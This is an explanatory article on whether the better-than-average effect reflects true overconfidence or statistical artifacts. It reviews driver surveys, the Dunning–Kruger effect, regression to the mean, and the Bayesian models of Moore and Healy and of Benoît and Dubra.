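# Is the better-than-average effect a statistical artifact?

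## What self-rating surveys found on easy and hard skills

The better-than-average effect is the finding that more than half of a group rate themselves above the group's average or median. Psychologists have reported it for skills such as driving and teaching and for traits such as honesty, and many took it as evidence that people are overconfident. Others, including some economists, have argued that part or all of the pattern comes from the wording of the questions, people's limited knowledge of themselves and others, or the ordinary statistics of uncertain estimates.

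In 1976–77 the College Board, which runs the SAT entrance exam for American universities, collected self-ratings from about a million students. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) reports that 70% of them thought they were above average in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. In another early survey, at the University of Nebraska, 94% of the faculty rated themselves above-average teachers.

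### Drivers and the median

The best-known example concerns driving. Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, asked 81 people in the United States and 80 in Sweden, mostly students, to compare themselves with the other participants. Some rated how safely they drove and others how skilled they were. Each person chose one of ten bands, from the bottom tenth of drivers to the top tenth. Among the Swedes, 77% placed themselves above the median for safety and 69% for skill. Among the Americans, 88% did so for safety and 93% for skill, and half of those who rated their safety put themselves among the safest fifth.

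Svenson's use of ranks matters because a majority of people can score above the mean. If nine people score 50 on a test and one scores 0, the mean is 45 and nine of the ten are above it. But at most half of any group can be above the median, which is the middle score when all the scores are put in order. In this example the median is 50, and nobody is above it.

Road accidents have the same lopsided distribution as the test scores. Most drivers report no accident over one to three years, so a minority accounts for all the reported accidents. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* (Elvik, 2013) gives data sets in which roughly 70% to 90% of drivers are safer than the mean driver. Most people who claim to be "safer than average" may therefore be right. Svenson's participants can't be defended this way, because they chose a position in a ranking.

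Another problem is that drivers may disagree about what good driving is. If one values caution and another quick reflexes, each can rank first by their own standard. Don Moore, a psychologist who studies overconfidence, makes this point in the essay *Who Are You Trying to Fool?* He adds that people claim much less superiority in intelligence when they estimate their percentile rank on an IQ test they have all taken. Economists have since objected separately that rational people with imperfect information could give answers like those Svenson collected.

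The finding is easy to reproduce. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,203 American drivers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On their reconstruction of Svenson's scale, 93% placed themselves above the median for safety and 91% for skill. One change weakens the inference, because these drivers compared themselves with other people in their state rather than with one another, and online workers could in principle drive better than the median driver in their states. However, only a very unusual sample would produce figures above 90% in this way.

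Koppel and colleagues also noticed that Svenson's scale had no box for the exact middle, because its bands went from 41–50% to 51–60%. They gave some participants a version with a box for 50%. About 15% of those rating their skill chose it, and the share rating themselves above the median dropped to 78%. The extra box hardly changed the share for safety (91%).

### The size of the effect across studies

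Zell and colleagues did the first meta-analysis of the effect, pooling 124 articles with 291 independent samples and more than 950,000 participants. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above the rating that would mean "average". By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

The effect was 0.89 for personality traits and 0.51 for abilities. It was 0.62 in studies that asked for a percentile, as Svenson's did. Zell and colleagues also calculated how large the effect would be if journals had strongly favoured positive results. Under their harshest assumption, the overall figure dropped to 0.50 and the figure for abilities dropped to 0.09, which is close to zero. Most of their other checks found little sign of such a bias, so 0.09 is a worst-case estimate. Still, the evidence that people overrate their standing is less secure for skills than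 for traits like kindness, which also have no agreed test to check self-ratings against.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

A high self-rating can be mistaken in more than one way. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguished three, and a quiz with ten questions is enough to illustrate them:

- **Overestimation** is believing that one's own score or ability is higher than it is. A student who answers three questions correctly and thinks she got five has overestimated her score.
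- **Overplacement** is believing that one stands higher relative to others than is warranted. If the same student thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself.
- **Overprecision** is being more certain of one's beliefs than their accuracy warrants. Suppose 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them in fact scored above five. As a group they were too sure.

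These errors don't always occur together. A student who got three questions right on a very hard quiz may overestimate her score, believing she got five, and also underestimate her rank, wrongly believing that most of the class did better. Moore and Healy distinguished the three errors because researchers had routinely treated them as products of the same psychological cause. In their count of empirical studies of overconfidence, about 64% dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and only 5% with overplacement, though a search for "better-than-average" found another 146 articles.

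The surveys of drivers and teachers are relevant only to overplacement. Even for overplacement, a better-than-average effect is a pattern in a group's answers, and concluding that people's beliefs about their rank are unwarranted requires a further argument.

### Easy skills and hard skills

Most adults think they are reasonably good at driving, leadership and getting along with others. In 1999, the psychologist Justin Kruger asked how people rate themselves on skills that most people lack. For his first study, he chose four easy and four hard abilities, using the self-ratings of 39 people to classify them. Another 37 people, all Cornell undergraduates, then estimated their percentile rank among their classmates on each ability. Afterward, they rated their own skill and their classmates' skill separately.

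The students placed themselves above the middle on all four easy abilities and far below it on three of the four hard ones. Their average self-rating was at the 65th percentile for driving, the 27th for juggling and the 25th for programming. The low ratings on hard skills are called the worse-than-average effect. Most of a class cannot rank below its own median, just as most cannot rank above it. A wish to look good does not explain this effect. Textbooks might now describe people as too modest if Svenson had asked about a hard skill such as juggling instead of driving.

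Kruger proposed that people judge their own skill first and then adjust too little for everyone else's. A student ranking herself at using a computer mouse starts from the thought that she is good at it and gives too little weight to the fact that nearly everybody is. With juggling, she starts from the thought that she can't do it and forgets that her classmates can't either. His data supported this explanation: students' ratings of their own skill strongly predicted their percentile estimates for seven of the eight abilities, while their ratings of classmates' skill predicted them weakly or not at all. He found similar results in two further studies, where participants took either a very easy or a very difficult test.

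The statistical part of that support is weaker than it looks. Moore (2007), in *When good = better than average*, pointed out that if everyone in a class estimated the class average correctly, they would all give the same number, and a number that does not vary cannot predict anything. Estimates of others would then seem to have no influence even if each student had made the comparison properly. The neglect itself may also be reasonable, because people know less about others than about themselves and may be right to guess cautiously about them. Moore and Healy developed this idea into a formal model.

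Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated Kruger's first study on a much larger scale. They recruited 756 American MTurk workers and kept 691 after exclusions. Of these, 240 rated themselves against other MTurk workers on the original eight abilities.

| Ability | Mean percentile, Kruger (1999) | Mean percentile, Korbmacher and colleagues | Effect size in the replication (standard deviations from 50) |
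|---|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 | 1.18 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 | 0.69 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 | 0.54 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 | 0.61 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 | 0.11 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 | −0.33 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 | −0.65 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 | −0.32 |

In the replication, people again rated themselves above average on easy abilities and below average on hard ones. Telling jokes was the exception in both studies, with an average too close to 50 to count as an effect in either direction. The above-average ratings were roughly as large as before, but the below-average ones shrank considerably. Apart from jokes, the hard abilities had an effect size of about −1.44 in Kruger's study, while none went beyond −0.65 in the replication. Zell and colleagues found a similar imbalance in seven samples that included both kinds of ability,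 with an effect of 1.10 for easy abilities and −0.52 for hard ones. Difficulty can make people rate themselves below average, but this effect is weaker than the above-average effect for easy abilities, which leaves some room for self-flattery.

Kruger inferred how difficult an ability was from how unskilled people said they were at it, whereas Korbmacher and colleagues asked participants directly. Their participants rated saving money, one of Kruger's easy abilities, as harder than telling jokes, but still placed themselves at the 63rd percentile for it. In the group that rated Kruger's original abilities, difficulty no longer predicted percentile estimates when the statistical model included people's ratings of their own skill. That result doesn't rule out Kruger's account, in which difficulty works by lowering people's view of their own skill. Once the model includes that view, there may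 be little left for difficulty to explain.

The other 451 participants provide better evidence, because Korbmacher and colleagues randomly assigned them to easier or harder versions of the same abilities. People who considered driving an automatic car in their home country put themselves at the 66th percentile on average, while those who considered driving a manual car abroad, on the opposite side of the road, put themselves at the 41st. The two groups of drivers differed only in the task they had in mind. Saving money was again an exception, since people who considered saving 20% of their income placed themselves about as high as those who considered saving 3%.

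### How the question shapes the answer

A simpler explanation for some of these results is that people asked to compare themselves with others may instead report how good they are. Moore calls this conflation, and expected it to be worst on vague scales, such as one that runs from "well below average" to "well above average". No rule fixes how much better than others a person must be to deserve a 6 out of 7, so people can rate themselves highly because they scored well on an easy task.

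Moore tested the idea by removing the other possible explanations one at a time. In one experiment, 114 participants saw the quiz scores of two strangers and rated each stranger against the other. They did not rate themselves, and they had complete information. The scores were 8 and 9 out of ten on an easy quiz, and 1 and 2 on a hard one. Since one stranger is better by as much as the other is worse, the two ratings should average 4 on a seven-point scale. With verbal labels from "much worse" to "much better", the average was 4.27 for the easy quiz and 3.96 for the hard one. When the labels gave the difference in points, from "3 points worse" to "3 points better", the averages were 4.03 and 3.97, and the gap between the quizzes was no longer statistically significant.

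Researchers can ask a direct question ("How creative are you compared with your coworkers?") or an indirect one, in which people rate themselves and others separately and the researcher subtracts one rating from the other. Chambers and Windschitl (2004), in *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*, noted that direct questions tend to give stronger effects, and Zell and colleagues' meta-analysis found the same pattern, with effects of 0.91 for direct questions and 0.70 for indirect ones. One explanation, based on Kruger's account, is that separate ratings make people think about others. Moore suspected that the vague scales were responsible instead. In an experiment with 139 students who took either an easy or a hard quiz, quiz difficulty accounted for 29% of the variation in answers on a vague direct scale and 17% in the indirect comparison. It accounted for only 14% when students were asked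 directly about their percentile rank, which suggests that directness alone did not enlarge the effect.

Conflation does not explain all of the better-than-average effect, and Moore presents it as one cause among several. In the same experiment, students who took the easy quiz still put themselves at the 59th percentile on average, and those who took the hard one at the 40th. Svenson and Kruger both asked for positions in a ranking, so vague labels cannot be the main source of their results. The format seems to matter little with drivers. Koppel and colleagues also tried a seven-point verbal scale, and the effect was no larger than on the percentile scales, and slightly smaller for safety. But a clear scale does not help much if each person means something different by "skilled driver".

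All of these surveys have a more basic limitation. Chambers and Windschitl observe that researchers rarely measure where respondents actually stand, so they can detect a bias in a group but cannot say that any particular person is wrong. Svenson, for example, had no driving test to compare with the answers. If 93 out of 100 drivers place themselves above the median of their own group, and all mean the same thing by skill, then at least 43 of them are in the lower half. The questionnaires don't show which drivers these are, or whether they flattered themselves or made a sensible guess from poor information.

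## Quizzes that compare estimated scores with actual scores

Unlike Svenson, researchers who use a quiz have an actual score to compare with each person's estimate. In the best-known comparison of this kind, Justin Kruger and David Dunning (1999) tested undergraduates on grammar, logical reasoning and humour, and asked them to estimate their percentile rank. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) report in *Why the unskilled are unaware* that students in the bottom quarter thought they were above the 60th percentile. Those in the top quarter placed themselves between the 70th and 75th, but they averaged about the 87th.

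Kruger and Dunning thought the weakest students lacked the skills they needed to notice their own mistakes. For example, someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and not notice the error. Psychologists now call the pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect.

### Regression to the mean

Part of this pattern would appear even if strong and weak students judged themselves equally badly. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people with extreme values on one tend to have less extreme values on the other, which is called regression to the mean. The lowest and highest scorers on a test will therefore usually give estimates closer to the average. McIntosh and Della Sala point out in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* that researchers use the same score twice, first to sort people into groups and then to decide whether their estimates are too high.

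*The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, describes a 2002 simulation by Ackerman and colleagues that produced this pattern with random numbers. They generated two numbers for each of 500 imaginary people, one for knowledge and one for self-rated knowledge, with a correlation of 0.19. The bottom quarter averaged −1.22 on knowledge but only −0.21 on self-ratings, so they looked overconfident, while the top quarter looked underconfident.

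By itself, regression produces errors of equal size at the two ends, whereas Kruger and Dunning's low scorers were much further off than their high scorers. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, explained the difference by adding a general tendency for people to rate themselves above average. (Joachim Krueger is a different psychologist from Justin Kruger.)

An invented example shows how the two parts combine. Suppose that people's estimated percentile rises by only 2 points for every 10 points of real difference in rank. The true ranks of the bottom and top quarters average 12.5 and 87.5. The errors then depend on the average estimate in the whole group:

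| Average estimate in the group | Bottom quarter's estimate | Error | Top quarter's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.5 | +30 | 57.5 | −30 |
| 65 | 57.5 | +45 | 72.5 | −15 |
| 35 | 27.5 | +15 | 42.5 | −45 |

The row with an average of 65 looks much like Kruger and Dunning's results, although everyone in it has equally poor self-knowledge.

Krueger and Mueller also repeated the original kind of study. They tested variables that might link low scores to poor self-assessment, as Kruger and Dunning's theory requires, and found none that did. When they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect, low scorers no longer made larger errors than high scorers. When predicting their rank, high scorers were more likely than low scorers to make the mistake of ignoring their own estimates of how others had done.

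One of Krueger and Mueller's corrections was for luck. A test measures ability imperfectly, so the bottom quarter of scorers includes some people who were unlucky that day and whose ability is better than their score. After Krueger and Mueller corrected for this in two data sets, much of the misjudgement among the lowest and highest scorers disappeared. Kruger and Dunning reanalysed their own data and replied the same year. They agreed that unreliable tests contribute to the pattern but denied that this could explain all of it.

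Ehrlinger and colleagues, a group that included Kruger and Dunning, later supported the reply with data from a real university exam. They asked 124 psychology students to estimate their results as they finished it. Students in the bottom quarter put their performance at the 61st percentile, when it was at the 15th. They also thought they had scored 30.4 points out of 40, but they had scored 22.2. The researchers then used a second exam, five weeks later, to measure how consistently students performed. The two sets of ranks correlated at 0.52, so luck could have affected them considerably. Yet correcting for luck reduced the bottom quarter's error in rank by only about 5 percentile points, from 49. Among top students, the correction reduced the error in estimated scores from 1.7 points to 0.2.

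This is good evidence against unreliable tests as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out regression to the mean. Replication Index argues that when a student who got 60% of the questions right on an exam is asked to estimate that score, the score contains no measurement error. Students' estimates can still correlate poorly with their scores because they have little idea how they did, and a poor correlation produces regression whatever its cause. In the exam study, the average percentile estimate rose only from 61 in the bottom quarter to 73 in the top quarter, while the true average rose from 15 to 87. Regression doesn't explain why students knew so little about their results.

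Regression explains who makes the largest errors, but it does not explain the better-than-average effect, because it cannot raise the average estimate of the whole group. Krueger and Mueller assumed a general tendency to rate oneself above average rather than explaining it away. The students in the exam study put their performance at the 68th percentile on average, and regression does not explain why that average was above 50.

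### Hard tasks and the search for a real deficit

If the group's average estimate determines who looks most mistaken, a hard task should reverse the pattern, as the last row of the table shows. Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested this in 2006 in three studies with tasks such as trivia and a word game, some chosen to seem easy and others hard. According to Ehrlinger and colleagues' account of the work, participants' estimates of their rank depended far more on which version they took than on how well they did. After easy tasks, low scorers were grossly overconfident and top scorers looked fairly accurate. After hard tasks, nearly everyone guessed low, so low scorers looked accurate and top scorers badly underrated themselves.

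Ehrlinger and colleagues objected that Burson's group had picked extreme and unfamiliar tasks. They also noted that Kruger and Dunning's tests were not easy. In one, the bottom quarter answered only 3.2% of the questions correctly and still greatly overrated their rank. This is a fair objection to the idea that difficulty explains every case, but Burson's results show that low scorers are not always the most mistaken.

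*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) reports the most informative later test. Earlier samples had been too small to show exactly how real and estimated scores were related. Jansen and her colleagues collected usable data from 3,515 people on a 20-question grammar test and 3,543 on a logic test, using materials close to the originals. They compared two models in which people combine their prior beliefs about their ability with an impression of whether each answer was right. In the simpler model, everyone misjudges individual answers equally often, while in the other, people with higher scores misjudge them less often.

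The second model fitted better on both tests. In its best fit for logic, people who scored zero had a 50% chance of misjudging whether an answer was right, the same as guessing, and people with a perfect score had a 35% chance. For grammar, the chance fell from 45% to 35%. The statistical evidence for this model was strong, but its squared prediction error was only about 1% lower than the simpler model's for grammar and less than 2% lower for logic. Much of the remaining error was scatter among people with the same score, which neither model is designed to predict. Low scorers seem to be somewhat worse at spotting their mistakes, but the simpler model accounts for most of the shape of the relationship between estimated and actual scores.

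Other recent results are mixed. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (2022) found that people with lower test scores estimated their verbal intelligence less accurately, though the correlation was weak (−0.17). It did not find this pattern for general, numerical or spatial intelligence. A 2024 study of creativity states its result in its title, *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*.

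### How a sensible guess becomes overplacement

In Jansen's simpler model, regression comes from how people estimate their own scores. People who are unsure how they did will reasonably adjust their guess toward the score they expected before the test, producing what is called a regressive estimate. Moore and Small (2007) argued that this adjustment leads people to think they are above average where they did well and below average where they did badly, because they know even less about others than about themselves. Moore and Healy turned the idea into a formal model.

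Suppose a student is about to take a ten-question quiz. Her score will be S + L, where S is the average score, which measures how easy the quiz is, and L is how far her skill or luck puts her above or below that average. She knows neither S nor L. Her prior, meaning what she believes before seeing any evidence, is that S is probably near some value m, with variance vS, and that L is probably near zero, with variance vL, so she does not expect to beat other people.

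After the quiz, but before she sees her mark, she has a gut feeling about how it went. This feeling is her signal, meaning her imperfect evidence about her score. It equals S + L + E, where E is a random error with an average of zero and variance vE. If all these quantities are normally distributed, then by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, her estimate should be a weighted average of her prior and her signal.

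The weight on her prior depends on whose score she is estimating. For her own score, only the E part of the signal is misleading, so the weight is vE/(vS + vL + vE). For another student's score, her own skill and luck (L) are also misleading, because they are unrelated to that student's, so the weight rises to (vL + vE)/(vS + vL + vE).

In their 2008 paper, Moore and Healy write the formula for one's own score with this second weight, which seems to be a slip. They also write that a student whose signal contains no error should simply believe it, and the prior drops out when vE is zero only with the first weight.

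Suppose m = 5, vS = 4, vL = 2 and vE = 2. The prior then gets a weight of one quarter when the student estimates their own score and one half when they estimate someone else's.

- If her signal is 9, her best estimate is 8 for herself and 7 for another student.
- If her signal is 1, her best estimate is 2 for herself and 3 for another student.

If a whole class takes an easy quiz on which the true average is 9, their signals will also average 9, so the typical student will believe that she scored 8 and that others scored 7. The class underestimates its scores by one point and overplaces itself by one point. On a hard quiz with a true average of 1, the class overestimates its scores and underplaces itself. Students can make these errors without reasoning badly, because a student who has only her own impression to go on can't tell whether the quiz was easy or she did unusually well.

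The difference between the two estimates equals vL/(vS + vL + vE) times the distance between the signal and the prior. It averages zero when a quiz is exactly as easy as expected. The model therefore explains why people feel superior after an unexpectedly easy task, but it does not predict a general tendency to feel superior. Moore and Healy say that people are not perfect Bayesians, but their predictions about direction hold as long as people's estimates fall between what they expected and what they experienced.

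### Eighteen quizzes with paid predictions

To test the model, Moore and Healy gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with easy, medium and hard quizzes on six topics in varying order. Before each quiz, and again after answering the questions, students gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They then marked their own quiz and estimated the other person's score once more before learning it. Students could expect to earn the most from their predictions by reporting their honest beliefs, and they also earned money for ranking highly on the quiz.

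The researchers measured overplacement by taking how far a student thought she had beaten the other person and subtracting how far she really had. A student who claimed to be two points better, and was, scored zero. These are the averages just after the quiz, before students learned their marks:

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
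| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

Students made all four predicted errors. They underestimated their scores and overplaced themselves on easy quizzes, and overestimated their scores and underplaced themselves on hard ones. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −0.64, so students tended to underrate their standing most on the quizzes where they most overrated their scores. This makes it hard to treat the two as one trait called overconfidence. Within a single quiz the correlation was positive, at 0.29, but this is trivial because a student who guesses too high about her own score raises both measures.

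Before the quizzes, students expected the same average score, 5.36, for themselves and for the other person, even though students who had signed up for an experiment advertised as "Tons o' Trivia" might easily have expected to win. There was no better-than-average effect until they had seen the questions.

Students' later estimates also used information roughly as the model requires. Moore and Healy measured how much students' guesses just after a quiz depended on their guesses before it and on their own actual scores. For guesses about a student's own score, the coefficients were 0.08 for the earlier guess and 0.86 for the actual score. For guesses about the other person's score, the coefficients were 0.28 and 0.31. The quiz's difficulty also helped predict guesses about the other person, so students were not just projecting their own results onto others. They seem to have considered how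 hard the questions would be for somebody else.

The model implies that estimates should be accurate when a quiz is as easy as expected, at a score of about 5.4, but the lines fitted to the data show estimates matching actual scores closer to 7. Moore and Healy suggest that people have better information about their scores on easy quizzes, since most know whether they have named the capital of the United States correctly. The underplacement on hard quizzes was also larger partly because the average hard score was 4.65 points below what students expected, while the average easy score was only 3.5 points above it.

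Students were also too sure of their estimates, which the model does not explain. They gave 90.5% confidence to ranges of scores that contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. This overprecision was worst before the quiz, when the ranges contained the true score 55.1% of the time, and much milder just afterward, when they contained it 85.6% of the time.

That first figure matters for the claim that nobody has to be making an error, because students who underestimate how much quizzes vary are in effect setting vS too low. If the student in the earlier example set vS to 1 instead of 4, a signal of 9 would lead her to estimate 7.4 for herself and 5.8 for others, a difference of 1.6 points instead of 1. Some of the overplacement on easy quizzes may therefore come from a mistake about how much quizzes vary, even if students then reason sensibly from their evidence.

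### Where this model and Kruger's account disagree

Kruger proposed that people adjust too little for everyone else's skill. His account and Moore and Healy's model both predict better-than-average effects on easy tasks and worse-than-average effects on hard ones, so those results are not evidence for one over the other.

The bias Kruger describes arises when people compare themselves with others. It can explain why direct questions about one's standing tend to produce stronger effects than separate ratings of oneself and others. Moore and Healy concede that their model cannot explain this difference, though they think the format of the questions may be responsible. In Kruger's account, the bias can also persist when people know exactly how others did, because they may ignore what they know, whereas in Moore and Healy's model it disappears once people know the scores.

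Their model explains why the effect appears even when people are not asked to compare themselves with others. The students in the trivia experiment estimated two scores separately, and the researchers subtracted one from the other, so the result cannot come from neglecting others while making a comparison. The model also predicts that people will err in opposite directions when they estimate their own scores and their rank, which Kruger's account does not address.

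Another prediction is that the effect should be larger when people know less about others. On easy quizzes, students who gave wider ranges for the other person's score overplaced themselves more (a correlation of 0.38), and on hard quizzes they underplaced themselves more (0.27). Moore and Healy also cite an experiment by Moore and Cain in which people thought they were no better or worse than others when chance alone decided the result, so that nobody had private information about their own performance. The two accounts are compatible, since people may know little about others and also neglect some of what they do know.

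The same reasoning applies to rare dangers, where a low risk is like a low score. Smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer but believe they are at less risk than other smokers. If they are unsure about their own risk and even less sure about other people's, they can make both errors without any wish to feel safe. Moore and Healy do not deny that such wishes exist. For instance, people lower their predictions as a test approaches, which the model does not explain.

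Driving is harder for the model to explain. Moore and Healy point out that beginners, who find it difficult, tend to think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers think they are better, which fits the general pattern. But the model requires a task to be easier than people expected, and someone who has driven for twenty years has had ample time to learn that most people can do it. The model applies only if these drivers still underestimate everyone else. The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra later showed that most people can rationally rank themselves above the median even when a task is no easier than they expected.

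## The proof that rational people can mostly rank themselves above the median

When most drivers rank themselves above the median, some of them must be wrong. Many psychologists assumed that those drivers had also reasoned badly. Benoît and Dubra (2007) disputed that assumption in *Overconfidence?*. People can be wrong about their rank even after drawing the best possible conclusion from their evidence, and that evidence can favour a high rank for most people at once. A later version of the argument appeared in *Econometrica* as *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011).

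### Three kinds of driver

Benoît and Dubra begin with a large population in which a third of drivers have low skill, a third medium and a third high. Over some period, a low-skilled driver has a 4/5 chance of causing an accident, a medium-skilled driver has a 2/5 chance, and a high-skilled driver never causes one. Everybody knows these figures, but at first nobody knows their own skill, so each driver's prior is 1/3 for each level.

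After the period, each driver's only evidence about their own skill is whether they caused an accident. Among 15 drivers, five at each skill level, an average of nine avoid an accident: one low-skilled, three medium-skilled and all five high-skilled drivers. By Bayes' rule, each of these nine should assign a probability of 5/9 to having high skill, 1/3 to medium and 1/9 to low. Of the other six, four have low skill and two have medium skill, so each should assign a probability of 2/3 to low skill and 1/3 to medium.

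| Drivers | Share of population | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 3/5 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Accident | 2/5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average belief | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A driver without an accident should think it more likely than not that they are in the top third. Their expected chance of an accident is 2/9, compared with 2/5 for the whole population. They should rank themselves above average by either standard, so the 60% of drivers without an accident do.

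Nobody in this population has made a reasoning error, which can be checked against the last row of the table. The average probability that drivers assign to being highly skilled is 3/5 × 5/9 + 2/5 × 0 = 1/3, which is the true share of highly skilled drivers. The mildly good news that the majority received is balanced by the very bad news that the minority received. A survey that only counts how many people rank themselves above average doesn't show this balance, because it counts a driver who is 56% sure the same as one who is certain.

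The same arithmetic can produce a worse-than-average effect. Suppose the three groups are learning to juggle (the numbers here are not Benoît and Dubra's). A low-skilled learner always drops a ball in the first minute, a medium-skilled learner does so with probability 3/5, and a high-skilled learner with probability 1/5. Nine of every 15 learners then drop a ball, and five of those nine have low skill. Each of the nine should estimate a 5/9 probability of being in the bottom third, so 60% of the learners rank themselves below average.

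### Apparent and true overconfidence

Benoît and Dubra call data "apparently overconfident" when more than half of a group ranks itself above the median. They reserve "truly overconfident" for data that no rational population could produce. They define a rational population as people who know the distribution of skill in the population, use it as the prior for their own skill, and update by Bayes' rule as they receive signals. Data that such a population could produce are "rationalizable". Benoît and Dubra also require the data to match what a model predicts on average, so nobody can rationalize a result by attributing it to chance.

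The proof shows that any share of people short of 100% can rationally rank themselves above the median. One construction needs only a pass-fail test. Suppose that 49% of people pass with probability 0.95, 2% with probability 0.90 and 49% with probability 0.85. Overall, 90% pass. Anyone who passes should raise their probability of being in the top 49% from 49% to 51.7%, so 90% of people can rationally bet at even odds that they are above the median.

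The result depends on people being unsure of their skill. If everyone knew their own skill exactly, a majority could not rationally claim to be above the median, and the same is nearly true if most people are almost certain of their skill. Benoît and Dubra think this helps explain why better-than-average effects tend to be weaker for specific, measurable attributes, which people know more about.

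Apparent and true overconfidence can lead people to act differently. In another of Benoît and Dubra's examples, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 1, but if both enter, the more skilled firm earns 1 and the other loses 3. Rational firms that have each seen an encouraging early sign may enter more often than they would if chance decided the winner, but they break even on average. If each firm instead gives itself a 3/4 chance of being the better one whatever the evidence, both always enter and lose an average of 1 each. In the first example, drivers with a clean record still have a 4/9 chance of not being highly skilled, so they have good reason to listen to safety advice.

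### Why a top group can attract twice its true share

More detailed rankings can reveal true overconfidence, but only if researchers know what people mean by their answers. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) give the example of a man who thinks there is a 45% chance that his IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. If the median IQ is 100, he can reasonably say he is above it, because he thinks there is a 55% chance that he is, or below it, because his expected IQ is 97.

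Suppose people answer with the median of their beliefs, so they place themselves in the top 30% only if they think they have at least a 50% chance of belonging there. Let y be the fraction of people in the top group, here 0.3, and x the fraction who place themselves in it. Each person who does so assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to being in the group, and everyone else assigns at least zero, so the average probability across the population is at least x/2.

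Suppose a fraction x of people place themselves in the top fraction y, each believing they have at least a 50% chance of being there. Then the average probability that people in the whole population assign to being in the top y is at least x/2. In a rational population, that average must equal y. If many people each have a well-founded 70% chance of being in the top group, about 70% of them are in it, and adding up over all levels of belief gives the group's true size. So x is at most 2y. Up to 60% of people can rationally place themselves in the top 30%, and up to 20% in the top tenth.

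The same reasoning works for any strength of belief. If a share x of people each give a probability of at least q to being in the top y, then qx is at most y. When people are certain, q is 1 and x cannot exceed y, which matches the ordinary intuition that only half of a group can be in its top half. At most 56% of people can be at least 90% sure that they are in the top half.

This formula also shows that when a very large majority of rational people rank themselves above the median, their average confidence must be low. About 93% of Svenson's American drivers ranked their skill above the median. If they were rational, they gave themselves on average at most a 0.50/0.93, or about 54%, chance of being above it. Many of them were probably more confident than that, but this is a guess, because Svenson's questionnaire did not ask how sure they were.

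The 2007 paper allows x to equal 2y. *Testing for Overconfidence Statistically* (Jin and Okui, 2018) restates the theorem from the 2011 article with a strict inequality, so x must be less than 2y. The difference affects only the borderline case, where everyone who claims a place in the top group thinks their chance of being in it is exactly 50% and everyone else thinks theirs is zero.

Conversely, if the share of people who place themselves in each top or bottom group is less than twice the group's true share, some rational population could have produced the whole set of rankings. Almost everybody can rationally rank themselves above the median, but no more than half can rationally rank themselves above the 75th percentile.

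There is no such limit if people average their beliefs about their skill and report where that level of skill would rank. Benoît and Dubra proved that any set of rankings is then rationalizable. They also showed that 99% of people can rationally believe that their mean skill is higher than the skill of 99% of the population. The construction in their proof is rather artificial. On a pass-or-fail test, 98% of people have exactly a 99% chance of passing, 1% have a slightly higher chance and 1% a slightly lower one. Those who pass should raise their estimate of their own chance by about half a millionth, which puts it above the true chance of everyone but the top 1%. The proof for complete sets of rankings needs a lopsided distribution of skill, which they concede could be a defect if a trait is distributed symmetrically.

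Benoît and Dubra also proved that if everyone reports the mean of their beliefs about a quantity, the reports should average to its true mean. Percentile ranks average 50 by definition, so expected percentile ranks should too, even though most people can rationally rank themselves above the median. On this reading, the psychology students who put their exam performance at the 68th percentile on average were truly overconfident, provided they knew how hard other students would find the exam.

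### Svenson's drivers and the limit

Svenson's ten bands allow a check on the limit. The figures below are sums of the shares in Jin and Okui's copy of his results. The limits assume that people reported the median of their beliefs.

| Group | Top 10% (limit 20%) | Top 20% (limit 40%) | Top 30% (limit 60%) | Top 40% (limit 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, safety | 5.7% | 22.8% | 51.4% | 65.7% |
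| Sweden, skill | 2.2% | 15.5% | 39.9% | 51.0% |
| United States, safety | 22.5% | 60.0% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| United States, skill | 19.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% | 80.5% |

The Swedes' answers on both safety and skill are within the limits. 51.4% of them placed themselves in the safest 30%, and up to 60% could rationally have done so. The Americans exceeded every limit for safety. For skill, 46.3% of them put themselves in the top 20%, where the limit is 40%, so Benoît and Dubra count the excess as 6 percentage points rather than 26. The Americans also exceeded the skill limit for the top 40% by half a percentage point.

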